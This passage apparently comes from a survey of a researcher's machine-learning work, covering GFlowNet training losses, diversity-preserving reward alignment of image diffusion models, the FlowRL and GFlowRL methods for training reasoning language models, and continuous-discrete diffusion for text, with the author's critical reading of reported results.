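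Zhang and colleagues also tested the method without the erased training images in step 1. The likelihood barely changed on the two patterns they tried, but a measure of the distance between generated and real samples more than doubled on both. They describe the overall harm as small, which is true only of the likelihood.

The method's main drawback is that it requires training a second network. The extra training is worthwhile if the user wants many samples later, because the GFlowNet produces each one in a fixed number of steps. A follow-up, *Consistent Training via Energy-Based GFlowNets for Modeling Discrete Joint Distributions* (2022), extended EB-GFN to model data together with their labels.

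### Longer building sequences

Trajectory balance was itself an answer to a scaling problem. Earlier GFlowNet losses checked one step or junction at a time, and *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) acknowledges that they need many updates to carry information from the final reward back to the first steps. Trajectory balance connects the reward to all the steps at once, but it has to process the whole sequence to do so. Zhang's next papers look for a compromise. They train a network to estimate the flow $F(s)$ through each unfinished object $s$, which makes it possible to check any stretch of a sequence, from step $m$ to step $n$:

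$$\left(\log \frac{F(s_m)\,\prod_{t=m}^{n-1} P_F(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}{F(s_n)\,\prod_{t=m}^{n-1} P_B(s_t\mid s_{t+1})}\right)^2.$$

For a whole sequence, $F(s_m)$ is $Z$ and $F(s_n)$ is the reward, and the formula becomes trajectory balance.

In *Let the Flows Tell*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2023) applied GFlowNets to hard problems on graphs, which are networks of points and links. One task is to find the largest possible set of points with no links among them. The GFlowNet adds one point at a time, and some sequences ran to about 400 steps, but a 40 GB graphics processor could handle only about 250 at once. To fit training in memory, they used randomly chosen single steps instead of whole sequences. They also used the number of points chosen so far as a running estimate of the reward, so that the model had a learning signal before the sequence ended.

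On graphs of 800 to 1,200 points, the GFlowNet found sets of 37.5 points on average, compared with 32.3 for a reinforcement-learning method and 43.2 for KaMIS, a conventional program written for this one problem. The GFlowNet's sets were about 13% smaller than those from KaMIS, but the trained GFlowNet processed the test graphs in less than four and a half minutes, while KaMIS took just over two hours.

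In *Diffusion Generative Flow Samplers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a sampler on stretches of every length from its runs. The task, common in physics and chemistry, is to draw samples from a distribution given a formula for relative probabilities but no data. The sampler starts from a simple distribution and moves a point in many small random steps, much as a diffusion model does. Two earlier samplers of this type, PIS and DDS, learned only from complete runs. Learning from partial runs made the training signal much less noisy than in PIS.

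They judged each sampler by how well it estimated $Z$. On a test distribution with 32 dimensions and 65,536 separate peaks, the new sampler was typically off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 3.2 for DDS and 4.0 for PIS. It also had the smallest error of the three on the other four tests, so partial runs did improve diffusion-based samplers. But FAB, a different type of method that combines a neural network with a more elaborate sampling procedure, was far more accurate than the new sampler on every test for which the paper gives FAB's result, and was off by only about 3% on the 32-dimensional one.

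Shorter stretches also don't help with parts of the space that the model never visits. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, note that training can correct errors only on the sequences sampled during training, so rarely visited regions may stay wrong. The loss can then be low even though the model misses whole groups of good objects. A common remedy is to train a second model that searches for large errors, which takes more computation. Dall'Antonia and colleagues instead make the GFlowNet itself sample more often the sequences it gives too little probability, such as B in the equal-odds example. Their method converged faster than ordinary trajectory balance on standard benchmarks, although their strongest guarantees cover only simplified cases. Reliable exploration is still an active research problem five years after the first GFlowNet paper.

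### Aligning image generators

In Zhang's work on image generators, "alignment" means only adjusting a trained model so that its images score well on a reward, which usually comes from a network trained to predict human preferences.

Zhang's paper from the Apple internship introduced a method called Diffusion Alignment with GFlowNet (DAG). DAG treats the reward as a black box and uses only the score it gives each image. Many reward networks can also supply a gradient, which shows how to change an image to raise its score. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), with Zhang as last author, uses this gradient in a method called ∇-GFlowNet.

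Liu and colleagues also changed the target. DAG aims for probabilities proportional to $R(x)^\beta$, where $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts. A large $\beta$ makes a GFlowNet behave almost like a reward maximizer: in the two-object example, $\beta = 10$ would give B more than 99.99% of the probability. The new target is

$$P(x) \propto R(x)^\beta\, P_{\text{original}}(x),$$

where $P_{\text{original}}$ is the model's distribution before the adjustment. If two images have the same reward and the original model was twice as likely to produce the first, the adjusted model should be too. This discourages it from forgetting what natural images look like.

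To measure diversity, Liu and colleagues generated 64 images, converted each into numerical features with the DreamSim network, and computed the variance of those features. Near-identical images give a variance close to zero. They also measured how far the images had drifted from those of the original model. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion after up to 200 updates with a reward for attractiveness. ReFL and DRaFT-LV maximize the reward directly using its gradients, while DDPO uses reinforcement learning without those gradients.

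| Method | Reward | Diversity (× 100) | Drift from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| DDPO | 6.68 | 33.0 | 312 |
| ReFL | 9.53 | 8.2 | 1,765 |
| DRaFT-LV | 10.21 | 6.4 | 1,854 |
| DAG | 7.73 | 15.9 | 595 |
| New target, no gradients | 7.20 | 19.4 | 1,065 |
| ∇-GFlowNet | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 |

The direct maximizers got the highest rewards but lost most of their diversity. DAG also lost more than half of its diversity, so the GFlowNet approach did not guarantee diversity in practice. ∇-GFlowNet kept about 83% of the original diversity at a slightly higher reward than DAG. Most of the gain seems to come from the gradients, since the new target without them preserved only slightly more diversity than DAG and drifted further.

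The comparison depends on the reward and on when training stops. With a different preference score, HPSv2, ∇-GFlowNet ended with less diversity than DAG (24.4 against 32.5), but it had also raised the reward much further. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the methods throughout training, and report that theirs offered a better trade-off between reward and diversity. Feature variance is also an indirect test, because it measures how different the images look from one another, not whether the model produces them in the intended proportions.

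Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, also treat alignment as sampling from a reward-weighted distribution, but they try to avoid the computation needed for retraining by steering the model while it generates an image. Their method requires no training for flow matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. For diffusion models, they found that the steering signal can act like an adversarial attack and leave visible flaws in the image.

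## Language-model research at Microsoft

Zhang's first four papers on language models in dblp date from 2025. Zhang is a middle author on *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* and *Next Semantic Scale Prediction via Hierarchical Diffusion Language Models*. The other two appeared at leading conferences in 2026 and continue the main themes of Zhang's PhD. *FlowRL* (ICLR) applies trajectory balance to reasoning models. Xuekai Zhu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University led the work, and Zhang is the third of its 23 authors. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (ICML), on which Zhang is last author, generates text by diffusion.

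### How maximizing reward narrows reasoning

To train a model on math problems with reinforcement learning, developers have it write out its reasoning, and a program checks the final answer. Two common training methods are PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the others:

$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

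It then makes the above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, instead of comparing answers within a group.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time, solves it by a symmetry argument 20% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Both approaches earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.8. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per approach, training raises each score, on average, in proportion to the approach's probability times its advantage over the average reward. This product is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ for algebra and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ for symmetry. Algebra's score rises faster only because the model already used algebra more often. The reward doesn't counteract this, since a model earns as much by always using algebra as by using both approaches.

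Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LaDi-RL* that training with GRPO improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt, but that the trained model solves fewer problems than the original when both get many attempts per problem. Some solutions that the original model would eventually have found have become too rare to appear in those attempts.

### Deriving the FlowRL loss

Zhu and colleagues start from trajectory balance. A language model writes from left to right, so each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has only one building sequence and the backward policy drops out. With $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ as the GFlowNet reward, the loss is

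$$\big(\log Z_\phi(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\, r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts.

In FlowRL, $Z$ depends on the prompt because each problem has its own set of possible answers. The method therefore trains a small three-layer network to estimate $\log Z$ from the language model's internal representation of the prompt, rather than learning a single number.

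By itself, this loss would train the model to give equal probability to all answers with the same reward, including pages of gibberish that end in the right number. Zhu and colleagues therefore multiply the reward by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the original model's probability of writing the answer, much as ∇-GFlowNet does for images.

Long answers also made the gradients explode, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), and answers can have about 8,000 of them. FlowRL therefore divides the log-probabilities by the answer's length $|y|$.

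Finally, generating answers is slow, so training reuses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated model. FlowRL multiplies each answer's loss by an importance weight $w$, which is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Limits on $w$ stop any single answer from dominating. The full loss is

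$$w\left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\,\hat r(x,y) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)^2,$$

with the same group-normalized reward $\hat r$ as in GRPO.

Trajectory balance shouldn't need such weights in principle, but without them the smaller model's average score fell from 35.63% to 26.71%, below GRPO's score.

Zhang had already worked on a related mismatch. In an August 2025 blog post, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), including Zhang, pointed out that training systems often use one program to generate answers and another to update the model. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so even newly generated answers effectively come from a different model. The team also used importance weights to correct for this difference.

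FlowRL is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than the contrast between "matching" and "maximizing" suggests. Leaving length normalization aside, Zhu and colleagues show that their objective amounts to maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}[\beta\, r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. GRPO's objective, as they write it, includes a penalty of the same kind. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *PowerFlow* that the best policy under such a penalty is itself proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times an exponential of the reward. On paper, then, the methods differ mainly in how much weight they give the penalty and how they train toward the target.

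### Results on mathematics and code

For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues trained the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, sampling eight answers per problem. They tested both models on six sets of competition and university-level problems and averaged accuracy over 16 attempts. For code, they trained a different 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

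| Method | Math, 7B | Math, 32B | LiveCodeBench, average attempt | LiveCodeBench, any of 16 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.02% | 22.68% | 30.68% | 49.46% | 887 |
| PPO | 31.98% | 43.25% | 35.10% | 54.48% | 1403 |
| GRPO | 32.48% | 38.34% | 32.75% | 52.32% | 1314 |
| FlowRL | 35.63% | 48.39% | 37.43% | 56.27% | 1549 |

The abstract reports that FlowRL outperformed GRPO by 10.0% and PPO by 5.1% on mathematics. These figures are percentage points and apply only to the 32B model. On the 7B model, FlowRL led GRPO by 3.2 points and PPO by 3.7.

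FlowRL's lead was also uneven. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, it scored lower than both PPO and GRPO at both model sizes, trailing GRPO by about 10 points on the 7B model. Part of the 10-point average lead comes from GRPO's poor performance on the Minerva problems, where it lowered the 32B model's score from 26.99% to 18.95%. All methods used the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps, but those settings may not have suited every method.

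Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the diversity of 16 solutions to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a high-school competition, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means at least 14 solutions take essentially the same approach, and a 5 means no approach appears more than three times. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the best of the other methods.

The FlowRL paper illustrates the difference between GRPO and FlowRL with a problem about the smallest sphere that can hold any box with a given volume and surface area. The GRPO model applied the same inequality three times and made no further progress. The FlowRL model assumed that two sides of the box were equal, which led to the cubic equation $a^3 - 27a + 46 = 0$ and the right answer.

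The ratings are weaker evidence than they look because they mostly measure the variety of failed solutions. The judge rated all attempts, right or wrong, and even the 32B FlowRL model got less than a quarter of its AIME attempts right. The LiveCodeBench results are a more direct test, because extra variety should help most when a model gets many attempts. FlowRL's lead over GRPO instead shrank from 4.7 points on an average attempt to 4.0 when one success in 16 attempts was enough, and its lead over PPO also shrank slightly. FlowRL was better at writing correct programs, but this test doesn't show that variety was the reason.

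### GFlowRL and the learned Z

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) examined which parts of FlowRL were necessary. Zhang is not one of its six authors, all of whom work at Microsoft Research. Two of them, Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao, had also worked on FlowRL.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the learned $\log Z$ with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The 7B model averaged 36.19% accuracy on mathematics with the random values and 35.61% with the learned $Z$, which suggests that the $Z$ network had not learned anything useful about each problem. They think it has too little time to learn, because it starts from random values and gets only a few hundred updates, whereas the language model is already well trained and needs only refinement.

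The mathematics of the loss suggests another reason. If the answers are sampled from the current model, any number that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the average gradient. Raising the probability of some answers has to lower the probability of others by the same total amount, so an equal push on all of them has no effect. A wrong $Z$ therefore makes training noisier but hardly changes its average direction, apart from side effects of length normalization and clipping. On this view, the experiment is strong evidence against learning $Z$ but does little to show whether matching a distribution is worthwhile.

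In a separate, more direct test of that question, Liu and colleagues trained small models to match an artificial distribution with three peaks. After 500 steps, both FlowRL and its random-$Z$ version still spread their samples almost evenly instead of concentrating them on the peaks. FlowRL may therefore remain far from its target distribution in a training run of realistic length.

FlowRL was also unstable. In the original project's public training logs, 55 of 421 steps had exploding gradients, which Liu and colleagues define as gradients of size one million or more. GRPO's gradients had an average size of 0.24. FlowRL failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token.

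The replacement for $Z$ needs no extra network. Under a perfectly trained policy, every answer to a given prompt implies the same value of $\log Z$. Liu and colleagues compute the value implied by each of the $G$ answers in the group and take the average:

$$\log Z(x) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(\beta\, r(x,y_i) + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)\big),$$

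where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answers. The earlier example with two objects, worth 1 and 3, shows how this works. If the model produces them equally often, they imply values for $Z$ of 2 and 6. Averaging the logarithms gives about 3.5, not far from the true value of 4. Once the model produces them in the right proportions, both imply exactly 4.

GFlowRL also limits how far a single unusual answer can move the model. With both changes, the 7B model averaged 40.92% on mathematics, and its diversity rating was 3.93, compared with 2.64 for FlowRL and 1.21 for GRPO. The limit seems to have mattered more than the new $Z$, since accuracy fell to 37.02% without the limit. Training with GFlowRL was also stable on both mixture-of-experts models. The larger one, with 235 billion parameters, averaged 83.35% with GFlowRL, compared with 82.40% with GRPO and 81.29% before training.

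These changes keep part of the original GFlowNet idea. Liu and colleagues prove that the model samples from exactly the intended distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\beta r}/Z$, if the loss reaches zero with no length normalization or clipping in effect, but they don't prove that training will bring the loss to zero.

Length normalization also changes the target considerably. For answers that all have length $L$, it has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $L$. With GFlowRL's default of $\beta = 8$ and answers of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer would gain a factor of $e^{8000}$ over an incorrect one. Much like a reward maximizer, a model that matched this target would almost never give a wrong answer when it could give a right one. But if the original model used algebra three times as often as symmetry in equally good answers, this model would keep that ratio, whereas plain reward maximization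 tends to widen it.

When lengths vary, the ratio shifts too. Liu and colleagues expect the effect to be mild, because answers to the same problem tend to have similar lengths. Chen and colleagues had a more serious problem when they used trajectory balance, without any outside reward, to make a model favor answers to which it already assigned high probability. The plain loss soon led to very short answers. Averaging over tokens helped at first, but the model later learned to produce repetitive filler. FlowRL and GFlowRL have some protection against this because they check the final answer and give no reward for filler alone.

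### Diffusion over words and vectors

Zhang's other main project at Microsoft changes how a language model generates text. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines continuous and discrete diffusion models. Zhang is the last author and a corresponding author, and the ICML 2026 version lists Zhang's affiliation as Microsoft Research, with a Microsoft email address. That version is more recent evidence of Zhang's affiliation than the December 2025 workshop program, but papers often list where an author did the work, which may not be where the author works now.

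Most diffusion language models start with every word masked and fill in the blanks over several passes. At each pass, the model either fills a blank with a word or leaves it masked. If it assigns "cat" a 55% probability and "dog" 45% but leaves the word masked, those probabilities are lost before the next pass. A continuous diffusion model represents each position as a vector, a list of numbers that can preserve this uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues prove that continuous models can represent strictly more than discrete ones of the same size. But continuous models have usually performed worse, partly because their final vectors are hard to turn back into words.

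Their method, CCDD, refines words and vectors together. Training works as follows:

1. Take a passage of text and have a separate pretrained model, such as Qwen3-Embedding, convert each token into a vector that reflects its context.
2. Mask some of the tokens and add random noise to the vectors.
3. Give both damaged versions to one network, which predicts the original tokens and the original vectors.
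4. Update the network on a weighted sum of the two errors.

To write new text, CCDD starts from masks and pure noise. At each step it updates the tokens and the vectors separately, but both updates use everything the network has seen:

$$p(x_s, z_s \mid x_t, z_t) = p(x_s \mid x_t, z_t)\; p(z_s \mid x_t, z_t).$$

Here $x$ stands for the tokens, $z$ for the vectors, and $s$ for a slightly less noisy stage than $t$. The vectors carry uncertainty from one stage to the next, and the tokens already chosen make the vectors easier to decode.

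Zhou and colleagues mainly measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to real text. On a standard billion-word dataset, CCDD had a perplexity of 29.22, compared with 39.17 for a masked diffusion model of the same size. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, perplexity fell from 33.78 to 29.18 at equal size and to 21.90 with a slightly larger network. However, CCDD benefited from vectors produced by a pretrained model with about six times as many parameters as its own network. With vectors from RoBERTa, an older model, and a different way of splitting text into tokens, the improvement was smaller, from 27.39 to 24.56. In that comparison, an ordinary left-to-right model of similar size reached 16.11 after training on twice as much text.

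CCDD also needed fewer steps to generate text. Its text after 8 steps scored better under GPT-2 Large than the masked model's did after 256. But neither model's text was good. With 512 steps, the reported scores correspond to perplexities of about 3,800 for CCDD at its best setting and 9,800 for the masked model, which means GPT-2 Large assigned very low probability to the text from both.

For logic puzzles, Zhou and colleagues trained models of 6 million parameters from scratch. CCDD's closest competitor was a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it answers. CCDD and the looped transformer both solved every Sudoku in the test, and they scored 91.9% and 91.3% respectively on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, CCDD reached 73.7% with three steps, compared with 68.2% for the looped transformer and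 52.0% for masked diffusion with 20 steps. These results support the idea that a continuous state helps with planning, but only in small models trained for one kind of puzzle.

Kang and colleagues, including Yizhe Zhang, a co-author from the Apple internship, tried a related design on larger problems. A diffusion model generates a plan as a block of vectors, and an ordinary language model then writes the answer from it. Both parts are trained with GRPO. Compared with ordinary token-level training, the system's single-attempt accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher on code and 5.7 points higher on mathematics. When given many attempts, it still solved more problems than the original model.
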